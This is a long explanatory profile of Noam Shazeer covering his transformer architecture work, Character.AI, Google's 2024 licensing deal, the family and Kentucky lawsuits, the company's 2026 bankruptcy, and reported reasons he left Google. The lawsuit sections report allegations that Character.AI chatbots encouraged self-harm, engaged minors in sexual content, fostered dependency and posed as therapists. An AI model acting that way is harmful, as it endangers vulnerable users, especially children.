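Many developers later adopted a compromise called grouped-query attention, in which each group of heads shares one set of keys and values. *GQA* (2023) presented it as a generalization of Shazeer's method. With eight groups, the cache in the example above would be 10 GiB. Grouped-query attention saves less memory than Shazeer's method but stays closer to the quality of ordinary multi-head attention.

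Of the three lines of work that Chen mentioned, Shazeer has the clearest claim to individual credit for this one, because he is the only author. The method was new, simple and effective, though it would be of little use without the transformer.

### Gated feed-forward layers

Three months later Shazeer made a similarly compact change to the other main part of the transformer. The original feed-forward layer multiplies a token's vector x by a matrix, replaces any negative numbers with zero and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried versions that multiply x by two matrices at the first stage, W and V, and use one result to control the other. The version that became best known is SwiGLU:

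FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂

Here ⊗ means multiplying matching entries, and Swish is a smooth version of the function that turns negative numbers into zero. Each entry of Swish(xW) controls how much of the matching entry of xV gets through, with values near zero blocking it. Because the new layer has three matrices instead of two, Shazeer made it a third narrower to keep the number of parameters the same.

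Log-perplexity fell from 1.677 to 1.636 with SwiGLU and to 1.633 with GEGLU, a close relative. The improvement was probably not due to chance, because in repeated shorter runs the gap between GEGLU and the original was more than ten times the usual variation between runs. A version that multiplied the two results together without Swish or a similar function reached 1.648, so the multiplication alone accounted for about two thirds of the gain.

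Shazeer credited the gate to Yann Dauphin and colleagues, who had introduced it in 2016 for a different type of language model. His contribution was to put variants of it into the transformer and compare them carefully. He didn't try to explain why they worked and attributed their success to "divine benevolence", a phrase he later used about language models in general. More than six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still described the theoretical reasons for their success as poorly understood.

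### What remains in the models of 2025 and 2026

Google and OpenAI do not publish the full designs of their leading models, so the best evidence of which ideas from Shazeer's papers have lasted comes from open-weight models. Developers of these models release the parameters for anyone to download and usually explain the design in a technical report.

Mixture of experts has become the normal choice for the largest language models. According to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), the most common design sends each token to several of many small experts, sometimes with an extra one that processes every token. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, uses 8 of its 384 experts for each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a model that uses 6 of 384, plus one shared expert. *K2-Horizon* (2026) and *Solar Open 2 Technical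 Report* (2026), the latter on a Korean model, describe smaller systems that also use only a small part of their parameters at a time.

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| K2-Horizon | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% |
| Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 15 billion | 6.0% |

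These developers choose several experts per token, which is closer to Shazeer's 2017 paper than to the single expert of 2021. But they have changed the balancing method. DeepSeek relies mainly on a correction to each expert's score. The training program raises the correction for experts with too little work and lowers it for those with too much. The correction affects which experts a token goes to, but not how much weight their outputs get. DeepSeek also kept a very small balancing penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

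Fedus and colleagues left training instability unsolved, and five years later it is still a problem. DeepSeek's engineers traced sudden jumps in training error to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the choice of experts seemed to make worse. Choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters helped, but the engineers wrote that they did not fully understand why.

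Attention has changed more. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 of the best open-weight models available on 22 September 2026. Only K2-Horizon still used full grouped-query attention throughout, while the others restricted attention to selected tokens or combined several methods. The older approach doesn't seem to have held K2-Horizon back, as its developers ranked it first or second among open-weight models on most of their tests of coding and of multi-step tasks with tools, though it did less well on advanced science. The survey can't show which type of attention is best, because the models also differ in size, data and training.

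Solar Open 2 uses softmax attention in only one of every four layers. The other three use linear attention, which keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of a cache that grows with the text. This cuts memory and computation to about a quarter of what softmax attention in every layer would need. The summary resembles the hidden state of a recurrent network, which the transformer's inventors had set out to remove.

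The most direct use of multi-query attention today is at DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-V4* cites Shazeer's 2019 paper for the way its heads share keys and values. The model takes the idea further by using a single vector as both key and value, and by merging the cache entries for every 4 tokens, or every 128 in some layers, into one. For a text of a million tokens, the cache is about 2% of the size it would be with a common form of grouped-query attention.

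*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model in which different layers also share keys and values, and most numbers in the cache take up only 4 bits. The main cache needs 890 bytes per token, apart from a small store for the most recent words. At that rate, a text of 32,768 tokens would take up about 28 MiB, compared with 80 GiB in the earlier example, though the two models differ in other ways too. Shazeer told Patel in February 2025 that a token takes up between a kilobyte and a megabyte, and 890 bytes is just below that range.

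His position pattern has lasted less well. DeepSeek-V4 rotates part of each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, and Solar Open 2 uses no explicit position information. Neither change is surprising, since the original pattern had already proved easy to replace in the 2017 experiments.

The gated layers spread widely and with fewer changes. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the major model families that adopted SwiGLU. PaLM is weak evidence of outside approval because it came from Google and Shazeer was one of its many authors, but LLaMA came from Meta and Qwen from Alibaba. Google's open-weight Gemma models use GEGLU, as *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) notes.

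DeepSeek also uses SwiGLU, but limits the values inside it to keep extreme numbers from destabilizing training. In its advice to chip makers, DeepSeek proposed replacing SwiGLU with a function that needs less computation and has no exponentials or division, because those operations delay the rest of the calculation. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still uses SwiGLU, at least in the part that processes images.

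## Character.AI, the 2024 Google deal and the court record

In January 2020, a month before Shazeer published his gated feed-forward layers, another team at Google described a chatbot called Meena in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020). The paper's first author, Daniel Adiwardana, better known as Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI with Shazeer in November 2021. The researchers wanted to know whether a single large network could hold a good conversation if it learned only to predict text. Many earlier chatbots relied on hand-built rules and separate modules. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters, and the researchers trained it for 30 days on 40 billion words of public social media conversations.

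The researchers tested the chatbot by asking people whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other remarks. A chatbot's score is the average of the two percentages. The second question penalizes evasive chatbots, which the researchers showed by building a dummy that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges found 70% of its replies sensible and none specific, so it scored 35%.

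Meena scored 79% in open conversations, compared with 86% for people talking to each other and 56% for the best of the older chatbots. Without its filter and tuned method of choosing replies, it scored 72%. The researchers also compared many versions of the model and found that the score rose almost linearly as perplexity fell, meaning that versions that predicted text better also conversed better. Shazeer has said something similar about next-word prediction in general.

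The test did not measure whether replies were true or how months of conversation with the program might affect someone. The researchers noted that XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot that scored only 31%, was built for long-term engagement, so the comparison probably favoured Meena. Character.AI would later depend on engagement too.

Shazeer was not one of the paper's 11 authors. His visible connection to Meena in early 2020 was that the team trained it with Adafactor, a memory-saving algorithm he had published with Mitchell Stern in 2018. He later worked with De Freitas on the project, which became LaMDA.

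Google did not release the chatbot. The most detailed account in the court record comes from Megan Garcia, who sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after her son's death. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) summarized her allegations in an order of 21 May 2025. She alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas asked Google to release LaMDA in 2021, and that Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology. She also alleged that they began work on their start-up before leaving Google.

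In an April 2023 interview, Shazeer was asked why Google had not released LaMDA. He answered that "large companies have concerns around launching products that can say anything". He guessed that Google had weighed the possible losses against the possible gains, and said a start-up could move faster. He did not suggest that Google had misjudged its own interests.

### The product and its users

Character.AI opened to the public on 16 September 2022, about ten weeks before ChatGPT. Its users talk to chatbots called Characters, which imitate fictional people, celebrities or types such as a teacher or an interviewer. Anyone can create one by writing a name, a description and a definition. The same language model generates the replies for all of them, so a Character is largely a set of instructions to that model. The basic service was free, and in May 2023 the company added a $9.99 monthly subscription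 with faster replies and some exclusive features.

The company raised $43 million when it started and $150 million in March 2023, in a round that valued it at about $1 billion. Together these equal the $193 million that Garcia described as a single round. Google became a business partner in May 2023, when it agreed to supply cloud computing, including specialized AI chips. According to Garcia, Google received in return a convertible note, a loan that the lender can exchange for shares.

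By January 2024, Character.AI had 3.5 million visitors a day, most of them aged 16 to 30. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) later put its monthly users above 20 million, citing a statistics website. Until August 2024, the app's listing described it as suitable for children aged 12 and over.

### What Google paid for in August 2024

On 2 August 2024, Character.AI announced a deal that gave Google a licence to the company's language models. Google rehired both founders and hired some of their staff, but did not buy the company, which kept its app, its users and most of its employees. Garcia wrote that several key employees moved, while TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai* described them as the research team. Press reports at the time put the number at about 30 of some 130 staff.

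The licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could keep using its models and license them to others. The defendants told the Florida court in April 2025 that only Google had a licence. Google also gave up its convertible note, which could have been converted into shares.

Neither company published the price. The *Wall Street Journal* reported $2.7 billion, a figure Garcia used in her complaint. The *New York Times* estimated that Shazeer owned 30% to 40% of Character.AI and stood to receive between $750 million and $1 billion. Those ranges imply that about $2.5 billion went to shareholders, since $750 million is 30% of that amount and $1 billion is 40%. If both newspapers were right, only about $200 million was left for everything else, including cash for the company itself.

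On those figures, outside investors who bought shares in the March 2023 round, which valued the company at $1 billion, would have received roughly two and a half times their money from the $2.5 billion payout less than 18 months later.

The Kentucky Attorney General called Shazeer a majority shareholder, which normally means someone with more than half of the shares. That conflicts with the newspaper's estimate. Shazeer may have held a majority before investors bought in, or the complaint may be wrong.

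### The price per month

Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI 22 and a half months after the $2.7 billion deal. Most of the money apparently went to Character.AI shareholders, many of whom never worked for Google. The price also covered a licence and a group of other researchers, and neither left with him. Dividing $2.7 billion by 22.5 months, which gives $120 million a month, therefore doesn't show what Google paid for Shazeer's work.

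His own estimated payout is a fairer starting point, but most of that also paid for shares. A stake of 30% to 40% was already worth $300 million to $400 million on paper at the 2023 valuation. Subtracting that leaves at most $450 million to $600 million that could plausibly be called a premium for his return.

| Amount | Per month over 22.5 months |
|---|---|
| Whole reported price, $2.7 billion | $120 million |
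| Shazeer's estimated payout, $750 million to $1 billion | $33 million to $44 million |
| The part above the 2023 value of his stake, $450 million to $600 million | $20 million to $27 million |

Even the last row probably overstates what Google paid for his time, because Character.AI had grown since March 2023 and its shares may have risen without any deal. But none of these figures includes his salary and share grants at Google, which are not public. Google also keeps the benefit of his work after he leaves, including any improvements he made to the recipe for Gemini in 2025. The calculation also leaves out the value to Google of having him there rather than at a competitor for those 22 months, which may have been a large part of the reason for the deal.

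### Antitrust review

The form of the deal mattered in competition law. In the United States, companies that plan to buy shares or assets above a certain value must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing the purchase. An exclusive licence can count as an asset purchase, but a non-exclusive licence generally does not, and neither does hiring people. A company can therefore use this kind of deal to get most of what it wants from a start-up without advance review.

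The US government can investigate a transaction whether or not anyone had to report it. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured its agreement with Character.AI to avoid a formal merger review. Google replied that it had no ownership stake in Character.AI and that Character.AI remained a separate company. No lawsuit, settlement or public clearance seems to have followed, so the department's view of the deal is unknown.

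Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed a similar deal in 2024, in which Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, another AI start-up, and licensed its technology. The regulator decided in September that hiring a team could amount to a merger, but it cleared the deal because it expected no serious harm to competition.

### Leaving for a competitor under California law

California law usually voids a promise not to join a competitor, which Google might have wanted from Shazeer after paying so much to bring him back. The state's rule against contracts that stop people from practising their profession dates from 1872, and since 2024 it has applied even if the employee signed the contract in another state.

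There is an exception for people who sell a business: an owner who disposes of all their shares in a company may agree with the buyer not to run a similar business where the company operates. Shazeer apparently received money for his Character.AI shares, so such an agreement is conceivable. But the exception fits awkwardly because Google did not buy Character.AI. A promise not to start another companion chatbot would also be unlikely to stop him from doing architecture research at OpenAI.

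Trade secret law is a more serious constraint. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it, and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Shazeer can therefore use his published papers anywhere, as anyone can, but he isn't free to use unpublished results from Gemini. Trade secrets can include failed experiments. Most new ideas in the field don't work, so a researcher who knows which ones failed at Google could save OpenAI a lot of computing time.

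The law is hard to enforce against knowledge in someone's head. Some American states let an employer block a move because the employee would inevitably use its secrets in the new job, but California's courts have rejected that reasoning. Federal law also bars judges from preventing a move merely because of what the person knows. An employer generally needs evidence that the employee took or used something specific.

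In 2017, Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber over Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars who had downloaded some 14,000 files before he left. Uber settled in 2018 for shares then worth about $245 million. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and received a pardon. There is no public sign that Google has accused Shazeer of anything similar.

A company can also try to keep people with money, for instance by spreading payments over several years so that anyone who leaves early loses the rest. No retention terms for Shazeer have become public, so it is impossible to tell whether he lost money by announcing his departure about six weeks before the deal's second anniversary.

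### The families' lawsuits

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, started using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. According to her complaint, he became dependent on the app within a couple of months, mainly through conversations, some romantic or sexual, with Characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of the Characters.

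Garcia sued in October 2024. She claimed that a defective product had caused her son's death and that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves, deliberately inflicted emotional distress and broken Florida's law against deceptive trade practices. Two Texas families brought similar claims in December 2024. One alleged that a chatbot had introduced their 17-year-old son to self-harm. The parents of Juliana Peralta also sued, in September 2025. Juliana, a 13-year-old from Colorado, had died by suicide in November 2023.

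Judge Anne Conway ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss Garcia's case in May 2025. At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decide only whether they would support a valid claim. Conway let almost all of the case continue, dismissing only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Her order contains no finding that the app harmed Sewell or that anyone acted wrongly.

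Google had argued that it neither made nor distributed Character.AI. Conway agreed that Google would not be liable merely because the start-up used technology similar to LaMDA that Google had already made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property to the product, and that the product could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. Conway held that these allegations, if true, could make Google responsible as the maker of a component.

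Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge of it. To show that knowledge, Garcia relied on internal Google reports about the dangers of LaMDA. The claim also requires substantial assistance, and ordinary business services don't count. The Supreme Court ruled for Twitter on that basis in 2023, in a case about terrorists who used the site as anyone else could. She treated Google's services differently because Garcia alleged that Google had tailored them to Character.AI's needs.

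All the defendants also invoked the First Amendment. Conway accepted that Character.AI could defend its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a language model's output is speech, which left the question open for later in the case. She wrote that the defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining how they were alike. FIRE, an American free-speech group, criticized her analysis as cursory in its write-up of the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*

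Shazeer first argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over him because he lived in California. Garcia conceded that the usual grounds for jurisdiction did not apply, but argued that Character.AI was his alter ego. She would have to show that its owners controlled the company so completely that it had no separate existence, that they used it for fraud or another improper purpose, and that this caused her injury. Courts rarely accept such arguments, because people form companies to limit their personal liability.

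Garcia did not use the phrase "alter ego" in her complaint, but she alleged that the founders personally wrote much of the model, set up the company to bypass Google's safety rules, and returned to Google leaving behind "a shell of a company". Conway wrote that these allegations could conceivably support the theory. She denied Shazeer's motion but let him refile it after 90 days, and she gave Garcia time to gather evidence about jurisdiction.

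Conway had only postponed the decision on jurisdiction, so her order was a smaller defeat for Shazeer than some accounts suggest. The Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represented Garcia, wrote that the founders were subject to the court's jurisdiction because of their personal involvement in the product. In August 2025 Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal of her order, and the founders again argued that they had no connection with Florida, according to *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). The Texas families had made the same alter-ego argument against them that April, according to *Character.AI Founders, Families, Debate Jurisdiction In Chatbot Suit* (Mealey's, 2025).

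Garcia filed her opposition to Shazeer's renewed motion on 8 September 2025. Eight days later, she testified to a Senate committee that Shazeer had bragged on podcasts that the platform's purpose was not to replace Google but to "replace your mom" (Garcia, 2025). The line sounds like a joke and proves nothing about what he knew of the risks to children, but it would have been uncomfortable to explain to a jury.

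On 7 January 2026, court filings showed that Google and Character.AI had agreed to settle the suits over injuries to minors, including the suicides of two teenagers, according to Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* (2025), which covers the Peralta case. The agreement in Garcia's case, which no jury heard, also included Shazeer and De Freitas. The parties did not disclose the terms. Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so the agreements are not evidence that the allegations were true or false. Because of the settlements, no court would decide in these cases whether Shazeer was personally liable for what Character.AI did.

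### Kentucky's case against the founders

On 8 January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI, Shazeer and De Freitas in state court. Google was not a defendant. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) called it the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. The Kentucky Attorney General alleged that the chatbots encouraged self-harm and exposed children to sexual content, that some posed as therapists or doctors, and that the company lacked effective age checks. In the complaint, the state described Shazeer as the product's central technical architect and accused him of directing the conduct at issue.

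Much of the case against Shazeer rests on his own interviews. In January 2023, he told an interviewer it was fun to "throw something out there" and let people use it as they liked. In another interview that April, he said of Character.AI that he wanted to "launch as fast as we can". These remarks are good evidence that he valued speed and experiment, but weaker evidence that he knew children were in danger.

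Kentucky tried to show that knowledge through events at Google, but got their order wrong. Its complaint says that Google decided not to release LaMDA after the engineer Blake Lemoine publicly called it sentient in June 2022, and that the founders then left despite knowing about these concerns. The founders actually left in November 2021, so they could not have learned of the concerns from Lemoine's public claim before starting the company, though he made it before the public launch in September 2022. Garcia's version, in which Google staff raised similar concerns while the founders were still there, fits the dates better.

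Timing also affects how much of the alleged harm Shazeer could be responsible for. He stopped running Character.AI in August 2024, but the complaint also covers features and safety measures that others chose in late 2025, including a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18 that Kentucky considered easy to evade.

The case was still open in October 2026, when an unredacted filing revealed further allegations about self-harm and extreme dieting. Shazeer therefore seems to have joined OpenAI while a state's lawsuit against him was unresolved. No court has found against him in any of these cases.

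### Bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, four months after Shazeer announced his move to OpenAI. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes or sells itself under court supervision. The company wrote in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it hoped to find a buyer who would keep the platform running, and that it would close the platform if it couldn't find one. It blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties.

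The lawsuits were the best-known part of Character.AI's troubles, and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* drew attention to them. But Koebler (2026) reported in 404 Media's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without the lawsuits. The figures come from a declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams, which Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarized from Koebler's reporting.

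In 2024 Character.AI spent $13.8 million a month on computing. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million in a month, and subscriptions peaked at $2.8 million. It cut its computing bill to $10 million a month in 2025 and about $7 million a month in the first eight months of 2026, but in August it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month. At the 2024 rate, the roughly $200 million that may have been left over from the Google deal would have paid for less than 15 months of computing.

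Part of the saving came from giving up the kind of work Google had wanted Shazeer for. Adams said the company had stopped developing its own foundation models, the large general-purpose models that such products run on, and adapted open-weight ones instead. The company's spending problem seems to have begun before it lost its founders and researchers, since the 2024 figures cover seven months in which Shazeer was still in charge. His departure may have made the problem harder to solve, and many employees later quit because they doubted that the company would survive.

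Koebler called the bankruptcy one of the first dominoes to fall in an AI bubble. That is a lot to conclude from one company, particularly one that had licensed out its main technology and lost its research team two years earlier. In *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, M.G. Siegler (2026), a technology writer and former investor, contrasted the $2.7 billion of 2024 with a $20 million offer from Disney for some of the company's assets, and wrote that deals of this type were turning out to be a disaster. The 2024 deal may have been one for Character.AI's remaining staff, but the company's early shareholders had already taken their money out, and Google's return depends on what Shazeer and the others contributed to Gemini.

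Disney did much the same as Google, on a smaller scale. In September 2026 it hired Character.AI's then chief executive, Karandeep Anand, as its first chief technology officer, and many of his technical staff went with him. *Business Insider* reported that Disney was paying $60 million to hire 66 of the company's employees. That is three times its $20 million offer, which Knapp (2026), in *Disney Readies $20 Million Bid for Character.ai Assets*, described as a bid for assets and Koebler described as being for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

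The users' conversations were the most sensitive asset for sale. On 14 October, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address privacy, age checks and child safety, Bot Mutiny reported.

Disney's $20 million offer was about 0.7% of the reported price of the Google deal, but the two sums were for different things. Google paid for a licence and for people, some of whom owned the company. By October 2026 those people had left and the company no longer developed its own models, so its brand and audience were probably its main remaining assets.

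Bot Mutiny and Koebler mentioned neither Shazeer nor the 2024 deal in their descriptions of the filings. The bankruptcy could still affect him. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses private lawsuits against the company, but not against its former officers, and it does not stop a state from enforcing its consumer laws. Kentucky could therefore continue to pursue Shazeer. Companies often pay their former executives' legal costs, but one that is selling everything it owns may be unable to.

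Creditors can sometimes also recover money that a company paid its shareholders, if the payment left it unable to meet its debts. Federal bankruptcy law covers payments made up to two years before the filing, and Character.AI filed ten weeks after the second anniversary of the deal's announcement. State laws often allow four years. No such claim over the Google deal seems to have become public, and anyone bringing one would have to prove that the company was already in serious financial trouble in 2024 or that the payments put it there.

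## Reported reasons for leaving Google

Shazeer gave no reason for leaving in his announcement, and no later interview or post explaining his decision is known. He had criticized Google when he left in 2021 and praised it after he returned in 2024. Fast Company quoted him as saying that Google had "the most brilliant group of researchers in the world" and leaders whom he loved and respected. He also said that Google owned much of the technology behind large language models and that bringing it back there was the right thing to do.

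Jeff Dean, who led Gemini with Shazeer, did give a reason when he left in August to start a company. He told the *New York Times* that outside a public company he would have more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries, even when doing so did not serve a purely financial interest, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). That reason is hard to apply to Shazeer, because OpenAI was preparing to go public when he joined.

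Reporters and commentators have suggested at least six reasons for Shazeer's move. Most of their evidence comes from other people at Google DeepMind, who were describing either their own frustrations or departures in general.

### The unnamed employees

Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) draws on conversations with half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees. Two *Fortune* articles followed in August. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three current employees and a former one, and *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites three current and two former employees. That adds up to about 15 people, but reporters often go back to the same sources, so there could be as few as six.

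Axios' sources asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, so readers can't tell whether any of them worked closely with Shazeer. None of them is quoted on his motives. The employees in Nolan's first article blamed the departures as a whole on aggressive recruitment by rivals, frustration at being behind, and the chance to get shares in companies before they go public. They weren't speaking specifically about Shazeer or John Jumper, a Nobel laureate who left for Anthropic the same week, although Nolan put their list directly after a sentence about the two men.

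Their accounts also date from July and August, after Shazeer had left, so his departure may have caused some of the low morale.

Google disputes that it has an unusual problem. It told Axios that a smaller proportion of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that more than 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted. An attrition rate counts a junior engineer and a Gemini co-lead equally, so it can fall while a company loses several of its leaders. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks researchers through public information, told Nolan that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Both companies' figures could be right, because Zeki's ratio also falls when hiring slows. Zeki leaves out managers and executives, so Shazeer, a vice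 president, may not be in its data.

Two common complaints about Google are poor explanations for a move to OpenAI. Several employees resigned over Google's April 2026 agreement to let the US military use Gemini on classified networks, but Nolan noted that OpenAI had signed a similar deal. Others disliked DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing, which since 2025 have included a six-month delay for some sensitive papers. OpenAI also keeps the designs of its leading models secret, so Shazeer could not have expected to publish freely there.

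### Shares in a company about to list

Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, published the week after Shazeer's announcement, gave a general financial reason for leaving Google. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and their shares might rise further than those of companies already publicly traded. One DeepMind employee told Nolan that there was "a lot of just hopping over to pre-IPO labs". The timing of Shazeer's move fits this explanation, since IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* put it only months before OpenAI's planned listing, although Huxiu expected the listing to be delayed until 2027.

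But Shazeer was already very rich, with an estimated $750 million to $1 billion from the 2024 deal. Economists often assume that the value of extra money depends on how much someone already has, and a common way to express this is

u = ln(w)

where w is a person's wealth, u is the benefit they get from it and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose OpenAI offered $100 million in shares, a figure chosen only for illustration. For someone with $750 million, the gain is ln(850/750), or about 0.13. For a colleague with $1 million it is ln(101/1), or about 4.6, which is 37 times as much. On this assumption, the prospect of a listing would explain an ordinary engineer's move much better than Shazeer's.

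There are good objections to this argument. The offer may have been much larger than $100 million, and wealthy people often keep seeking more money. The formula also leaves out that a researcher may want a large grant because it shows how highly a company ranks him among his peers, or because he wants to own part of what he builds, even if he never needs to spend the money. And once Shazeer had received the 2024 payout, it gave him little reason to stay at Google, unless part of it depended on his staying.

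Shares do less to explain why he chose OpenAI over Anthropic, since both companies were about to go public. Nolan reported that 25% of the people in Zeki's data who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Another 21% went to Meta, which has been publicly traded since 2012, so they must have had reasons other than an upcoming listing, such as Meta's large cash offers. It is not known whether Anthropic made Shazeer an offer.

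### Gemini's position

The DeepMind employees were clearest about their frustration with Gemini. "We're behind," one told Axios. Three engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the delays to the next large Gemini model on a failure to prioritize coding. One said the mistake began in summer 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search business and competing with ChatGPT on conversational ability.

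Someone who wants to work on the best model might well leave a company that has fallen behind, but the most visible signs of trouble at Google came after Shazeer announced his move on 17 June. In May 2026 Google had promised the new model for June, so it had not yet missed that deadline. As a co-lead he would presumably have seen a delay coming before the public did. But Gemini had been widely considered the best model in the world only seven months earlier. The lead in this field changes hands quickly, and he had more power than most people to help Google regain it.

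He was also partly responsible for Gemini, so his position differed from that of an engineer who disagrees with decisions made higher up. He may have argued for more work on coding and lost, or he may have shared the priorities that his colleagues later criticized. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (*Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, 2026) wrote that neither he nor Dean was the problem and blamed Google's culture. They work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on AI and chips, and cite nobody close to Shazeer.

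### Computing power

Complaints about a lack of computing power have better sources, because several former researchers made them under their own names before Shazeer left. The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg article from May, describes how Google's researchers compete with its products and outside cloud customers for its AI chips, known as TPUs. Andrew Dai said he left because he could not get enough TPUs to build a model that understood images better. He also said that in 2024 a large training run led Google to pause some research projects for about three months, and that some people abandoned their work.

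However, most of these researchers had lost out to Gemini, which Shazeer helped run. Tom McGrath, who left in 2023, said that people worked on language models partly because they would otherwise get no chips. Dai described colleagues choosing short-term questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini. As a Gemini co-lead, Shazeer would have been among those who benefited most from that system. Ioannis Antonoglou's complaint is closer to Shazeer's situation, because he worked on Gemini and thought it got too little computing power for the later stages of training. But he left in 2024, before or around the time Shazeer returned.

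A version of the argument about Google's cloud customers fits Shazeer better. According to The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips*, CNBC reported in August that researchers were frustrated because Google sold scarce chips to outsiders, including Anthropic. A CNBC source cited by The Decoder said that Google allocates its chips years in advance but can change its priorities with little notice. Kan and colleagues estimated that more than 20% of the TPUs shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 would be sold directly to Anthropic, in addition to those it rents.

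If Shazeer wanted to test new designs, he could have lost chips to those customers as well as to the next version of Gemini. A researcher can't easily solve this problem with their own money. Shazeer's estimated payout before tax would have covered only four and a half to six years of computing at the rate Character.AI spent in 2024, and Character.AI was a much smaller operation than Google.

Google told Bloomberg that it had a rigorous process for balancing customers' needs against long-term research. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, admitted that the company was short of computing power for the time being, but said its leaders made sure DeepMind had what it needed for cutting-edge models. OpenAI also has to divide its chips between research and ChatGPT users. There is no public account of how much computing power Shazeer had for his own experiments at Google.

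Anna Goldie told Bloomberg that Google offered her more computing power when she was about to leave. She left anyway and founded a company with Azalia Mirhoseini, who had worked with Shazeer on the 2017 mixture-of-experts paper. Goldie said she had since found about as much computing power as Google had offered, and no longer had to ask "like 10 layers above me for permission".

### Slow approval

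Shazeer left Google in 2021 after it refused to release the Meena chatbot, and Huxiu argued that the same problem drove him out again. Its staff writer Zhao Zhige reported that Shazeer, after returning to Google, proposed a light, highly interactive chatbot for the general public. Google's safety, legal, search and cloud teams all had to review it, Zhao wrote, and each round of changes took months. OpenAI, by contrast, could release a product quickly once its engineers had shown that it would work.

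This is one of the few specific claims about Shazeer's second return to Google, but Zhao did not say where it came from, and no other outlet seems to have confirmed it. The article appeared the day after the announcement, which left little time for new reporting. Kan and colleagues also called Google "extremely bureaucratic" and "painfully slow", but they were judging the whole company.

Shazeer also knew how Google worked when he returned in 2024. At Character.AI he had been free to launch whatever he liked, and he gave that up for a company whose caution he had already criticized. He may have believed that ChatGPT had changed Google, then found that the company had not changed enough. Even so, slow product approval would be an odd reason to become head of architecture research, a job that mostly involves internal experiments. It would be a stronger reason if the reviews also delayed his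 research, but Zhao did not claim that they did.

### The posts on Google's internal forums

In 2025 The Information reported that Shazeer had argued with colleagues on Google's internal forums about transgender identity, the conflict in Gaza and other subjects, and that Google had deleted some of his posts. That spring, he replied to a post about how employees could support transgender and nonbinary colleagues on International Transgender Day of Visibility. He wrote, "I do not believe that humans have an attribute called gender." He also wrote that he did not believe God puts people in the wrong bodies or that it is acceptable to sterilize children, and that others had a right to their beliefs, which he did not share. The site's reporters, Sylvia Varnham O'Regan and Erin Woo, had seen a copy of the post.

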